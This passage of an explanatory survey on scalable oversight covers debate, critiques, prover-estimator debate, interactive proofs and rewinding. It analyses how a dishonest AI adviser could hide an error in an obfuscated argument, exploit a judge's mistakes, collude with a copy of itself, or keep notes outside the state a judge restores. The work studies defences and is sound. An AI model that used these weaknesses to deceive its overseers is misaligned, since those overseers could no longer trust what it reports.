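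They also proved that for any question debate can settle efficiently, the judge needs to read only a number of bits proportional to log n. The debaters still exchange all their messages, and then one of them writes out the judge's computation for the other to cross-examine. This final critique saves the judge from reading the debate, but it can't replace the debate itself.

A critique that only points to a line also doesn't change what the judge could verify in principle. If the answer has a million lines and the critic can only say which one is wrong, a patient judge could find the error by checking every line. The second quantifier extends what the judge can verify only when there are far more possible flaws than anyone could try, as with the 53 trillion floods. The wrong digit in the addition problem and the misspelt "principals" in Saunders and colleagues' sample are both flaws a careful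 judge could find alone. Pointing them out saves time, which may well be useful, but it isn't evidence that critiques let the judge handle a harder class of questions.

With a single critique, as in debate, the judge checks one small claim instead of the whole answer. But unlike debate, a single critique can't break down an objection that the judge is unable to check. A critique of the critique handles the cases where one reply settles the matter, but covering all of PSPACE requires a number of turns that grows with the size of the question.

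### Is all useful help a kind of critique?

Saunders and colleagues used the polynomial hierarchy to compare methods of training models, including some that involve no critic.

| Training method | What people provide | What training rewards | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Example answers | Answering as a person would | 0 |
| Iterative refinement | Edited answers | Answers that people can't improve | 0 |
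| RLHF | Evaluations of answers | Answers in which people find no flaws | 1 |
| Two-step debate | Evaluations of critiques | Answers with no critique that people judge valid | 2 |
| Two-step recursive reward modelling | Evaluations of critiques, and of answers with a critic's help | Answers in which people with a critic's help find no flaws | 2 |

Imitation is at level 0 because a person has to solve a problem to demonstrate the solution. Saunders and colleagues also put editing at level 0, since people still supply the answers, and they expect editing to become less useful as models grow more powerful. RLHF is at level 1 because the model finds the answer and people only evaluate it.

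The two methods at level 2 differ in whether the critique decides the verdict or only advises the judge. This makes no difference here because the theory assumes the judge knows exactly which flaws are disqualifying. Hubinger (2020), in *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, showed that recursive reward modelling reaches the same complexity class as debate when the number of layers is unlimited. At least in theory, then, the number of layers matters more than which of the two methods is used.

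Saunders and colleagues conclude that the help needed to climb the hierarchy is "inherently critique-like", because a typical problem at the second level is to decide whether there is an answer with no recognisable critique, so the judge only has to recognise critiques. Li and colleagues mention that large-scale training in mathematics has already added another layer, in which one model critiques a proof and another critiques that critique.

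This conclusion is partly a matter of definition. In the formula ∃a ∀c V(x, a, c), a critique is anything that makes the judge reject the answer, even if it doesn't identify a specific flaw. In Irving and colleagues' holiday example, if the judge can rank any two destinations, a two-step debate finds the best one, because the second debater can beat any other choice by naming somewhere better. "Bali" then counts as a critique of "Alaska" without pointing to anything wrong with Alaska. The second level covers arguments for a rival answer as well as critiques in the ordinary sense, and a critic trained only to find faults might never propose the rival.

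### A critique can prove an answer wrong, but its absence can't prove it right

When the answer is fixed, a short proof is enough to show that it is wrong, but generally not to show that it is right. For example, a flood that strands the van proves that the plan is bad, but the judge can accept the plan only because a critic looked for such a flood and didn't find one.

Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, use this asymmetry to rank models on mathematics that people can no longer fully follow. The models set each other problems and critique the answers. Every critique must include a "witness", such as a counterexample to a lemma, that the judge can check by reading a small part of the answer. An answer counts as correct if no critic produces a valid critique of it. If the judge upholds only valid witnesses, a rejected answer is certainly wrong,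 but an accepted answer might have been rejected with a better critic or a judge who had more time.

Marro and colleagues tried this with eight models and found that the rankings were stable and correlated with other measures of ability. That is good evidence that the method can rank models, since missed flaws may affect all of them to a similar extent. It is much weaker evidence that any particular accepted answer is right, especially because only the model that set the problem critiques a rival's answer to it.

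How much an accepted answer deserves to be trusted depends on how often the critic finds flaws that exist. Let q be the share of answers that are flawed, and let d be the share of flawed answers in which the critic produces a valid critique. If the judge never upholds a false critique, the share of accepted answers that are flawed is

```
q (1 − d) / (1 − q d)
```

With 30% of answers flawed, the results are as follows.

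| Flawed answers in which the critic shows a flaw (d) | Accepted answers that are flawed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 17.6% |
| 80% | 7.9% |
| 95% | 2.1% |
| 100% | 0% |

The theory assumes the last row, where the critic always finds a flaw if there is one. Adding a second critic with d = 80% would lower the 7.9% to 1.7% if the two critics' misses were independent, but would not lower it at all if they missed the same flaws. If the second critic is a copy of the first, their misses are likely to be closer to identical than to independent.

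In longer debates, the judge can no longer be certain even that a rejected answer is wrong. If the proposer can reply to a critique, a rejection means only that the proposer found no good reply, and a better proposer might have found one. In the prime-counting debate, a proposer who correctly says 168 could still lose by wrongly splitting the total into 94 and 74. Neither acceptance nor rejection is a proof, because both depend on how well the debaters played. Irving and colleagues accept this, and treat a single line of argument between strong opponents as evidence about all the arguments the judge never sees. An advantage of stopping after one critique is that a judge who can check it can reject an answer without trusting either model.

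### How far the assumptions hold

All the results about levels assume optimal play. Hubinger points out that they show only that a model trained to the optimum would be right, not that the judge could verify the answer. In a comment on his post, a reader objected that no physical machine can solve problems outside P. If that is so, no one can build the optimal debater for a PSPACE problem, and arguments about how it would behave can't establish that a real model is safe. Another commenter replied that it is still useful to know what would happen at the optimum, just as a proof that a learning algorithm eventually converges is some reason to trust it. The objection seems right about guarantees, but the levels are still useful for comparing protocols, because an exchange that can't settle a question with perfect critics won't settle it with worse ones.

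The commenter who replied also pointed out that complexity classes describe how difficulty grows with problem size, whereas people have fixed limits. A person can solve a small instance of a logic puzzle that is hard in general, but can't multiply a trillion numbers together, though that is in P. We therefore can't use the theory to determine whether a reviewer with one critique can check a particular 50-page proof.

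The assumption that the judge never errs on the last message is fragile, because it must hold for every message a model could write. Suppose the judge wrongly upholds one in a thousand false objections. A critic that can try a thousand independent false objections to a sound answer before choosing one has a 63% chance of finding one that the judge upholds. Under optimal play the critic searches all possible objections, so if a persuasive false one exists, the sound answer loses. Letting the proposer reply could rescue the answer, but then the proposer has the last word and can search for a false reply that saves a flawed answer. Adding a turn changes which of the judge's mistakes the models can exploit, but it doesn't make those mistakes rarer.

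These mistakes are also unlikely to be random. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues warn in *Confirmation Bias* that human evaluators' biases can lead to systematic errors. Irving (2025) suggests in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* that we allow for this by assuming the judge is wrong on at most a small share ε of questions, without assuming which ones. The debater who attacks a claim may then overwrite the judge's answers on any set of questions within that share. The other debater can win only with an argument that survives the changes, so an argument that depends on one doubtful judgement fails.

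As Irving says, a judge's error rate depends on which questions one counts. A judge may be wrong on 1% of the questions people usually ask, while trained debaters steer towards strange questions that fall mostly within that 1%. Likewise, a judge's accuracy on a random sample of critiques may be a poor guide to its accuracy on those an optimising critic selects. One reader asked how anyone could measure ε for questions with no known answers. Irving replied that larger teams with more expertise and time could give some idea of it, or that developers might raise ε until the method stopped being useful and then lower it a little.

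Under the formulas, an answer is wrong only if someone can state a flaw that the judge can check. Marro and colleagues explicitly assume this, and note that it fails for subjective evaluations and for some claims that something exists when no example is given. They also let critics object that an answer is too obscure to check, but the critic must identify the missing step or undefined term. This prevents a proposer from winning just by leaving out steps, but it also rejects some correct answers that are badly explained. It helps less when the answer is written out in full and the critic, with limited computing power, can tell that something is wrong but not where.

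## What if the critic knows an answer is wrong but cannot show where?

A critic can have good reason to think an answer is wrong without being able to find the mistake. Barnes and Christiano reported this problem in *Debate update* (2020), after testing debate with people as both debaters and judges. A dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. Barnes and Christiano had fixed several other weaknesses of debate by changing the rules, but they had no fix for this one, which they called the obfuscated arguments problem. They thought it might also limit iterated amplification, a method in which a model answers a hard question by splitting it into easier ones.

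### One bad step in a hundred

Suppose a proposer's argument has 100 steps, the conclusion depends on all of them, and exactly one is false. The critic knows that the conclusion is false, but every step looks equally plausible to it. If it critiques one step at random, it has a 1 in 100 chance of picking the false one (1/N for an argument with N steps). Otherwise the judge checks a true step, finds nothing wrong and accepts the answer.

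A full debate doesn't improve these odds. Suppose the proposer presents the argument as ten claims, each resting on ten steps. The opponent disputes one claim, the proposer lays out its ten steps, and the opponent disputes one of those. The chance of reaching the false step is 1/10 × 1/10, or 1 in 100 again. If each claim splits into q subclaims and the debate goes d levels deep, the chance is 1/q^d. The debate saves the judge some reading, but the honest debater is still guessing, as the lone critic was. In the prime-counting debate, by contrast, the critic could win because it could count the primes in each half and see which total was wrong.

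The critic could raise its chance of success to 10% by naming ten steps. Naming all 100 would guarantee success, but the judge would then have checked the entire argument. The judge also can't rely on a critic's claim that there must be a mistake somewhere, because a critic can say the same about any sound argument. Believing such claims would lead the judge to reject every long answer, but ignoring them would mean accepting 99% of the obfuscated ones.

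A critic can know that a step is false without knowing which one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with an example from the 2020 work. Let x be the product of two very large primes, and suppose the proposer claims that x is prime. It divides the numbers from 2 to the square root of x into ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor of x. Exactly one of these claims is false, but to identify it the critic would have to find a factor, and the RSA encryption system is secure only because no one knows how to do that efficiently. The critic can still tell that x isn't prime, because some fast tests for primes don't look for factors. For instance, if x is an odd prime, dividing 2^(x−1) by x always leaves a remainder of 1. For x = 15, 2^14 is 16,384, which leaves a remainder of 4, so the test shows that 15 isn't prime without finding 3 or 5.

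In this example, a critic that can write whatever it likes can ignore the proposer's ranges and show the judge the test. Debaters in a recursive debate can't do this, because the rules make them choose one of the proposer's subclaims. Obfuscation therefore defeats a written critique only if the judge also can't check the critic's evidence that the conclusion is wrong. That could happen when the critic relies on many weak cues, or on an argument as long as the proposer's. These conditions are narrower than the ones that defeat a recursive debate, but many hard questions probably meet them.

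### Writing out the whole argument

Doubly-efficient debate, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed in 2023, avoids the problem by giving up recursion. The proposer has to write out its complete argument in steps that a person could judge. For a large code change, Brown-Cohen and colleagues explain, this would mean documenting how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible objection in advance. An honest debater can then always win with a realistic amount of computing power, because it can check the steps one at a time until it finds a false one.

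A single critique can play the opponent's role here, because the critic only has to cross-examine the written-out argument.

The disadvantage of doubly-efficient debate is that the models must write out the whole argument, so it works only for questions where the argument is short enough. If each claim splits into ten and the argument is ten levels deep, the full argument has ten billion steps, while a recursive debate states only 100 subclaims on its way to the bottom. A model may reach an answer by a fairly short computation that would be far too long if every step had to make sense to a person. Li and colleagues consider writing out the whole argument infeasible in most cases.

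### Giving each step a probability

In prover-estimator debate, the opponent no longer has to find the flaw. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call the proposer the prover and its opponent the estimator. A debate goes as follows.

1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator gives a probability that the answer is yes.
2. The prover splits its claim into subclaims. The estimator gives probabilities for them, including how likely each combination of true and false subclaims is.
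3. The prover picks one subclaim and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high or too low.
4. They repeat the last two steps on that subclaim until they reach one that the judge can decide.

The prover gains points in proportion to the estimator's error if the prover identifies the direction of that error correctly, and loses points if not. In every round before the last, the error is the difference between the probability the estimator gave a claim and the probability its new estimates for the subclaims imply. In the last round, the judge's verdict replaces the new estimates.

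Suppose a wrong argument has ten steps, all of them necessary, and neither side knows which one is false. The estimator can say that each step is 90% likely to be true and that exactly one is false. It thereby gives the conclusion a probability of zero, although it considers each step probably true. The prover picks a step and says that 90% is too low. If the judge finds the step true, the prover gains 0.1, and if it is false, the prover loses 0.9. On average it gains nothing:

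```
9/10 × 0.1  −  1/10 × 0.9  =  0
```

A prover that knew where its error was could gain 0.1 every time by choosing one of the other steps. But an estimator that can use the prover's abilities could find the error too. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove more generally that, for every strategy the prover might use, there is an estimator whose probabilities the prover can't distinguish from the truth on average. This estimator needs only somewhat more computing power.

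How much more compute the estimator needs depends heavily on how many subclaims the prover splits each claim into. The bound on the estimator's compute includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims. This factor is 512 for three subclaims and about a billion for ten. The proof also constructs the estimator by a procedure that no one could run, because it requires the true answers. It therefore shows that a good enough estimator exists, but not that training would find one. Because the estimator's best strategy depends on the prover's, Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend training the estimator several times for each update to the prover.

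Sound arguments are harder to protect. Suppose all ten steps are true, and a dishonest estimator again says that each is 90% likely and exactly one is false. It is completely wrong about the conclusion but only ten percentage points out on any single step, so the prover has only a small error to expose. Brown-Cohen and colleagues compensate by raising the stakes in every round by a factor ρ, which limits how sensitive the conclusion may be to its parts. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has a chance of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion has a chance of at most ρε. If ten steps are all necessary, ρ is 10. (An earlier preprint had an error in its main theorem because it defined stability with conditional probabilities, and the July 2026 version corrects this by using the probability of each subclaim on its own.)

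A prover can lose even when it is right if its only argument is more sensitive than the chosen ρ. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the judge couldn't tell such an argument from an obfuscated one. A lack of stability never helps a wrong answer, so the stability assumption matters for usefulness rather than safety. The prover needs only one stable argument for each answer, and training should push it towards that argument, but it must be able to answer every subclaim in the argument correctly. Mathematical proofs are an obvious example of unstable arguments, since one false lemma can ruin a proof, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest leaving them to software that checks formal proofs.

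A critic could write all the estimator's probabilities in a single critique, though a critique that never claims a specific flaw would be unusual. With only that critique, nothing would stop the critic from calling every sound argument doubtful, so the prover has to be able to challenge one of the probabilities and have the judge settle it. If the judge can check the subclaims directly, a critique and one critique of that critique are enough. If not, the critic and prover need another round for each further level of subclaims.

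### How much the conclusion depends on its parts

Li and colleagues simplify this in their 2026 protocol for the same class of stable arguments. The proposer splits its claim into subclaims and labels each one true or false. The critic never has to identify which subclaim is false. If it shows that the conclusion is too sensitive to the labels, the proposer loses at once. Otherwise, the critic picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities calculated from the structure of the argument, and they continue with that one. The judge decides the last subclaim they reach.

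Suppose a claim counts as true if most of the 99 papers on the subject support it, and the proposer lists 66 as supporting it. If the claim is false, at most 49 papers support it, so at least 17 of the 66 must be wrongly listed. A critic that checks one of the 66 at random therefore has at least a 17 in 66 chance (about 26%) of finding an error. If the proposer lists only 50 papers, one wrong listing is enough to overturn the result, and the critic can object that the argument is too sensitive to a single error.

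The general rule uses a quantity from complexity theory called fractional block sensitivity. A sensitive block is a set of subclaims that would reverse the conclusion if all their labels were changed. The critic gives each subclaim i a weight t_i, which can't be negative, and makes the total as small as it can:

```
ρ  =  the smallest possible  t_1 + t_2 + ... + t_q
      such that the weights in every sensitive block add up to at least 1

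chance of picking subclaim i  =  t_i / ρ
```

If the proposer's conclusion is wrong, the subclaims it has mislabelled form a sensitive block, because correcting them would reverse the conclusion. Their weights add up to at least 1 out of a total of ρ, so the critic picks one of them with probability at least 1/ρ. The probability that it does so at every one of d levels is at least 1/ρ^d. Li and colleagues show that this is the same ρ as in prover-estimator debate.

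| How the conclusion depends on 99 subclaims | ρ | Chance of catching a wrong conclusion, one level | Two levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| All must be true | 99 | 1% | 0.01% |
| Most must be true; the proposer labels 50 true | 50 | 2% | 0.04% |
| Most must be true; the proposer labels 66 true | 3.9 | 26% | 6.6% |
| Most must be true; the proposer labels all 99 true | 2.0 | 51% | 26% |
| One must be true; the proposer labels one true | 1 | 100% | 100% |

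The bottom row describes a claim that something exists, backed by an example. A critique that names a flaw is such a claim, while "This answer has no flaws" belongs in the top row.

Unlike prover-estimator debate, this protocol has a guarantee for each individual question, and honesty is each side's best strategy whatever the other does. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it uses only the judge's verdicts and no information about how the judge reaches them. For the argument with 100 necessary steps, their proof implies that the judge must check at least 90 steps for a procedure to be right 95% of the time, both when the argument is sound and when it isn't. So the new protocols make the proposer lose for relying on an obfuscated argument at all, without finding the bad step in it.

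A critic can write in a single critique that "the conclusion fails if any one of these 100 steps is wrong," and the judge can confirm this from the form of the argument. If the argument is stable and the judge can check its subclaims directly, the critic can also use one message to pick a subclaim at random for checking. Repeating this raises the chance of catching an error. With 66 papers listed, ten random picks have about a 95% chance of catching a wrong conclusion. If the judge is reliable, the extra picks don't make it more likely to reject a sound answer, because the critic only asks for a paper to be checked, whereas eight forced critics would each have claimed a flaw.

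Several rounds are essential only when the subclaims are themselves too big for the judge to check. If the argument has five levels like the one with 66 papers, a single debate catches a wrong answer about once in 880 attempts, and a 95% chance of catching it takes about 2,640 debates. This is far less work than checking all 9.5 billion subclaims at the bottom, but it requires an extremely accurate judge. A judge who wrongly faulted 1% of sound subclaims would make the proposer lose about 1% of debates when its answer was right and 1.1% when it was wrong. Li and colleagues treat the judge's verdicts as correct, so their guarantee doesn't cover such errors.

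### Can models name the flaws they detect?

All of this concerns flaws that are hard to find by computation. A model may also fail to state a flaw because it is bad at writing critiques, or because it noticed something it can't put into words. Saunders and colleagues measured how often their 2022 models fell short in this way. They compared three abilities of the same model by using each to choose between answers:

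```
generation (G)       quality of one answer
discrimination (D)   quality of the better-looking of two answers,
                     according to the model's own estimate of whether each has a flaw
critique (C)         quality of the better-looking of two answers,
                     after the model critiques each and a judge rates the critiques

discrimination-critique gap  =  D − C
```

The judge was a person for summaries and a program with access to the right answers for the synthetic tasks. A positive gap means that selecting by the model's own flaw estimates produced better answers than selecting by its critiques.

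| Task | What a critique has to name | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising one aspect of a text | Any flaw | Positive |
| 3-SAT: choosing true or false for each variable so that every clause of a formula holds | A clause that fails | Positive |
| Addition | A wrong digit and its correct value | Negative |
| Putting words in alphabetical order | Two words in the wrong order, or a missing or extra word | Negative |
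| RACE: reading-comprehension questions | A question with a wrong answer, and the right answer | Negative |

For summaries, the gap stayed about the same from the smallest model to the largest. It may have shrunk with model size on most of the synthetic tasks, but it grew on RACE. Saunders and colleagues concluded that the gap depends on the task and saw no clear sign that larger models would close it.

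When Saunders and colleagues measured critique, they let the judge throw out invalid critiques, so the model could guess at a flaw and have the guess checked. The model had no such help when it estimated whether an answer was flawed, so a negative gap doesn't mean that it can explain more than it knows. Saunders and colleagues suspected that the negative gaps would disappear if the model had to rate its own critiques, but they didn't test this on the synthetic tasks. Human oversight can provide the same help, since a person who reviews critiques can also discard bad guesses.

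The positive gaps need to be interpreted just as carefully. Saunders and colleagues point out that a model could recognise a labeller's writing style and know that this labeller's summaries tend to have flaws, without having noticed a flaw in the current one. In 3-SAT, however, the critic sees the whole solution and can test each clause quickly. Doubly-efficient debate requires this situation, and a short program would find the failing clause every time. The gap there must therefore come from the models' weakness as critics, which better training could fix, rather than from the difficulty of the problem.

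With the summaries, people chose better answers when they saw eight critiques of each answer than when they saw only the one the model rated most helpful, but even eight seemed to fall short of the model's own flaw estimates. Using critiques to choose from four answers was consistently better than using them to choose from two. Choosing from eight was possibly worse than choosing from four, though the data were noisy. This suggests that a proposer trained hard against these critics would have found answers whose flaws the critics missed.

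Critiques could do better than flaw estimates in one case. If no one knows about a certain kind of security hole, the training labels won't mark code as flawed for having it, and a model trained on those labels won't learn to flag it. A critic could still describe the hole, and a person could then confirm it.

These models are now several generations old. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) tested newer ones, the latest from spring 2025, on long solutions in medicine, science, mathematics, programming, law and Lojban, a constructed language. Experts had marked and described the errors. The models had to determine whether a solution was flawed and, if so, identify the error, and another language model judged whether it matched the expert's description. In the law, Lojban and surgery sets, the tested models worked sentence by sentence. The best scores were as follows.

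| Subject | Telling sound from flawed (F1) | Naming the expert's error (share of flawed cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Medical exam questions | 0.94 | 80% |
| Graduate-level science | 0.80 | 69% |
| Mathematical theorems | 0.87 | 87% |
| Arguments about programs | 0.97 | 77% |
| Law | 0.90 | 82% |
| Lojban | 0.90 | 87% |
| Surgery | 0.94 | 82% |

Subtracting one column from the other would not give a reliable discrimination-critique gap, because the scales differ. A model that called every science solution correct would have an F1 score of 0.67 but would name no errors. Comparing models with each other is safer. GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 and o3-mini at telling sound science solutions from flawed ones, but clearly worse at naming the errors. The other two models didn't share this weakness, so it can't be a fixed property of the task.

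Part of the shortfall in the science row also reflects disagreement about what the error is. Even when Recchia and colleagues gave o3 both the correct and the flawed solution, it named the same first error as the expert only 79% of the time. The best score without that help was 69%, so the models probably missed some errors they could have recognised, but the two scores' uncertainty ranges overlap.

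These results are encouraging about flaws that experts can find. They provide little evidence about obfuscated arguments, because an expert had already located every error in the scored cases. Testing obfuscation would require long arguments that are known to reach false conclusions, but in which no one has found the faulty step.

The hardest set, which is closer to the judge's own problem, consists of arguments that give the right verdict on a program for the wrong reasons, such as a critique that rejects a faulty program but blames a line that works. The best model identified the argument's flaw in 40% of cases, compared with a human baseline of 26%. Recchia and colleagues found that both models and annotators often missed subtle errors when the argument reached the right verdict. A judge scored only on verdicts would get full marks for accepting such a critique.

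## Does a guarantee require a second adviser?

People usually prefer debate to consultancy because a second adviser can expose the first one's mistakes, and judges have often been more accurate with debates in experiments. But a judge can also get a guarantee from a single adviser who might be lying. In an interactive proof, one powerful adviser tries to convince a weaker judge. Adi Shamir proved in 1992 that such proofs cover every question in PSPACE, the same class that long debates reach (written IP = PSPACE).

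This result is consistent with the earlier finding that a judge with one adviser can decide only questions in NP, because that judge just read what the adviser wrote, whereas the judge in an interactive proof asks questions and chooses them at random. The randomness is essential because an adviser that could predict every question could write out the whole conversation in advance, and the judge would again be reading a fixed proof.

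### How random questions replace an opponent

In the prime-counting debate, the critic knew which half of the range had the wrong count and led the judge to it. A judge without a critic could pick a half at random at each split, but would pick the half with the error all ten times in only 1 of 1,024 attempts. An interactive proof avoids this problem by restating the claim as an equation about polynomials, so that a lie about one item gives a wrong result for almost every possible question.

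Suppose there are four items, labelled (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1), and only the last is flawed. The formula g(x, y) = xy gives 1 for the flawed item and 0 for the others. The adviser claims that there are no flaws, which would mean the four values add up to 0. All the arithmetic keeps only the remainder after division by 101.

1. The judge asks for the straight-line formula s(x) = g(x, 0) + g(x, 1). The true answer is s(x) = x, but then s(0) + s(1) = 1, which would reveal the flaw. The adviser therefore answers s(x) = 0.
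2. The judge picks a random number from 0 to 100, say 37. The adviser must now defend the claim that s(37) = 0, when the true value is 37. Two different straight lines meet at most once, so the adviser had at most a 1 in 101 chance of escaping here.
3. The judge asks for the formula t(y) = g(37, y), which is really 37y. The adviser lies again and answers t(y) = 0.
4. The judge picks another random number, say 52, and works out g(37, 52) without help. The product is 1,924, which leaves a remainder of 5. The adviser's formula gives 0, so the judge rejects the claim.

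The adviser's total chance of escaping detection is at most 2 in 101. With 60 variables and a much larger prime in place of 101, the same method covers more than a quintillion items, and the judge still evaluates the formula only once. Computer scientists call this the sum-check protocol, and the proof of IP = PSPACE builds on it.

### Why human judgement breaks the one-adviser proof

In the last step, the judge evaluated g at (37, 52), which isn't one of the four items. That was easy because the judge had a formula for g. But suppose the items are clauses in a contract, and only a lawyer can tell whether a clause is acceptable. The judge can ask the lawyer about any of the four clauses, but no clause corresponds to (37, 52).

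In complexity theory, an oracle answers questions without revealing how it works. A result relativises if it still holds when everyone can consult an oracle, whatever its answers are. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) point out in *How to Avoid Debate* that IP = PSPACE doesn't relativise, but Irving and colleagues' result about debate does. In a debate about the contract, one side can write down a verdict on every clause and the other can point to a wrong verdict. The lawyer then reads only that clause, and it doesn't matter how the lawyer reaches a decision.

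A single critique works the same way. If the critic can find the wrong verdict, the judge needs to consult the lawyer only once, so critiques don't share the weakness of the classical one-adviser proof.

Oversight often depends on black boxes. Chen and colleagues' examples are a long contract that someone would have to read closely and an answer that depends on a large database such as the web. They quote the alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute as saying that a result about interactive proofs must relativise to be relevant to AI safety. This is right about most questions on which a person would want a critic's help, but a little too strong in general, because some useful questions, such as what a fully specified program outputs, don't involve a black box.

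Barbara, Chiesa and Guan proved in 2025 that no one-adviser protocol can efficiently handle every computation that uses a black box. Chen and colleagues explain the difficulty roughly as follows. If a contract is acceptable only when all 10,000 of its clauses are, the result depends on the verdict for every clause. When the verdicts follow no pattern, checking other clauses won't reveal a lie about one of them, so the judge would have to check nearly all of them. For claims like this, an opponent who knows where the lie is can point the judge to it, which random questions can't do reliably.

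### Claims that survive a few wrong answers

Chen and colleagues avoid this limit by restricting the computation. They call a computation ε-robust if changing up to a share ε of the black box's answers can't change the result. Suppose an adviser claims that most of 10,000 emails are relevant to a lawsuit, when only 4,000 are. To make the claim look true, the adviser must misreport more than 1,000 emails, so the computation is robust to errors in 10% of the answers. A judge who checks 29 of the adviser's verdicts at random has a 95% chance of finding a false one.

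The judge has to stop the adviser from changing its verdicts after seeing which emails the judge picks. The judge also has to confirm that the verdicts lead to the claimed result, which is harder when the computation is more complicated than a count. Chen and colleagues' simplest protocol for robust computations handles both problems.

1. The adviser runs the whole computation and records every question to the black box and every answer.
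2. It sends the judge a cryptographic fingerprint of the record, which prevents it from changing the record later.
3. It proves, by an existing one-adviser method, that the recorded answers lead to the claimed result.
4. The judge picks 2/ε entries at random, the adviser reveals them, and the judge puts those questions to the black box.

If the result is false, more than a share ε of the recorded answers must be wrong, so the judge's picks miss every wrong answer at most 13.5% of the time. Allowing for the other steps, Chen and colleagues prove that a false claim succeeds at most half the time. With 10% robustness, one run takes 20 questions. Five runs take 100 questions and reduce the chance of accepting a false claim to about 3%. Software can do everything except answer the questions in step 4, so a person would have to make only those 100 judgements, even if the full computation needed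 millions.

This guarantee holds only if the adviser can't break the fingerprint. Chen and colleagues also give protocols that work against an adviser with unlimited computing power, but these need longer conversations, and more questions if the computation's queries depend on earlier answers.

Another of their protocols needs just one question to the black box and doesn't require robustness, but the black box must be a low-degree polynomial that the judge can evaluate at points like (37, 52). Any database can be extended to such a polynomial, although someone the judge trusts would have to provide the extra values. But a lawyer's opinions about clauses can't be extended so that the judge could ask the lawyer about the extra points.

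Chen and colleagues consider robustness a natural requirement, since people make mistakes and an important result shouldn't depend on a few of their answers. They suggest making tasks robust by asking several people and taking the majority answer. This makes each verdict more reliable, but it doesn't help much with an all-or-nothing claim. Suppose five people judge each of 100 clauses, and all five reject the same clause. The adviser has to misreport only three of the 500 answers to make the contract look acceptable, and the judge would need about 500 random checks to have a 95% chance of finding a misreported answer.

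### Questioning the same model twice

A judge can rewind an AI model, which is impossible with a human adviser. In *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) let the judge save the model's state, ask a question, then restore the saved state and ask a different question, which the model answers with no memory of the first. In a simple chat, the judge can do this by deleting the last exchange and continuing from the one before.

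Rewinding replaces the cryptographic fingerprint. Once the model has worked out its record, the judge asks for one entry, rewinds the model to that point, and asks for another. The model's answer about entry 7 can't depend on whether the judge also asks about entry 12, so the model is as constrained as if it had written the record down. The judge then checks some of the recorded answers against the black box.

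For robust computations, Guan and colleagues prove that a model with a correct result can always convince the judge, while a model with a wrong result succeeds at most a third of the time, however much computing power it has. Each run takes about 1.8/ε questions to the black box, where ε is the robustness. At 10% robustness, three runs take about 54 questions in total and bring the chance of false acceptance below 4%. The judge's software normally has to process a description of the whole computation first, but only once for all inputs.

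Avoiding cryptography matters because the adviser may be much better at breaking cryptographic schemes than the judge is at choosing secure ones. Guan and colleagues cite recent AI-discovered results, still under review, that would overturn long-standing assumptions about which problems are hard if correct.

They also show that rewinding is as powerful as questioning several advisers who can't communicate, much as detectives interview suspects in separate rooms. A second adviser can therefore be useful even if it is as dishonest as the first. Debate needs more, because one debater has to expose the other's lies. Guan and colleagues describe this as assuming that one of the models is truthful. An opponent trained to win might be enough, but a copy of the proposer could miss the same errors or cooperate with the proposer.

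The guarantee fails if the model can keep notes anywhere that the judge doesn't restore, such as a file or an outside website. Such notes would be hard to rule out for an agent with internet access, but much easier for a critic that only reads and writes text.

Guan and colleagues measured how much work the protocol takes, using an image classifier as the black box. The classifier guessed a handwritten digit from six pixels, and the computation took a majority vote of its guesses on up to 67 million sets of six pixels from the same image. The median number of questions the judge asked the classifier stayed between 74 and 80, and the judge had less than a one in a trillion chance of accepting a false result. For the largest computations, the adviser took about 60 times as long as running the computation alone would.

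The savings are less impressive than they look because the judge could have estimated a majority vote from about the same number of random samples without an adviser, as Guan and colleagues acknowledge. They also selected images with fairly one-sided votes. The protocol should be more useful when the computation does something complicated with the answers, but they haven't yet tested this.

These protocols require the following resources, ignoring logarithmic factors. The number of questions is for one run, and the chance of error per run varies between protocols.

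| Protocol | What it can verify | What it assumes about the advisers | Questions to the black box |
|---|---|---|---|
| A critique of a full record | Any computation | The critic finds and reports a wrong entry if there is one | 1 |
| Chen and colleagues, with a fingerprint | ε-robust computations | The adviser can't break the cryptography | 2/ε |
| Chen and colleagues, without cryptography | ε-robust computations with d levels of dependent questions | Nothing | About d/ε |
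| Chen and colleagues, polynomial black box | Any computation using such a black box | The adviser can't break the cryptography | 1 |
| Guan and colleagues | ε-robust computations | The adviser has no memory outside the saved state | About 1.8/ε |

### One conflict among 20 requirements

All of these protocols treat the black box's answers as correct by definition. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) instead studies a person who questions one model and may make mistakes when checking its answers. Its main example is a conference organiser reviewing a model's claim that a schedule has no conflicts. The organiser picks requirements at random, such as that a speaker's keynote and panel don't overlap, and checks them against the records.

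Suppose the schedule violates exactly one of 20 requirements. If the organiser picks each requirement to check at random from the full list, every check has a 1 in 20 chance of finding the conflict. The chance of missing it after n checks is 0.95ⁿ, so the organiser needs 59 checks to bring that chance below 5%. If a critic names the double-booked speaker, the organiser needs only one check.

An organiser could also go through the list once, which takes 20 checks. Random draws are worthwhile only when a false claim would violate many requirements. For example, if it had to violate at least a fifth of 2,000 requirements, 14 random checks would be enough.

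When the critic says nothing, the advantage shifts to the checks. A schedule with a conflict would have less than a 5% chance of passing 59 checks. That figure comes from the list of requirements and holds however deceptive the model is. The critic's silence would be equally strong evidence only if the organiser knew that the critic reports 95% of conflicts, and the organiser can't learn that from the schedule.

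### When the judge makes mistakes

Zhang and colleagues propose a rule for accepting a claim based on the checks it passes. Let q be the highest chance that a false claim passes a correctly performed check, and c the lowest chance that the person performs the check correctly. In the worst case, a false claim always passes when the person makes a mistake.

```
chance that a false claim passes one check  ≤  1 − c (1 − q)
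evidence score after n passed checks        =  1 / [1 − c (1 − q)]ⁿ
accept when                                    score ≥ 1/δ
```

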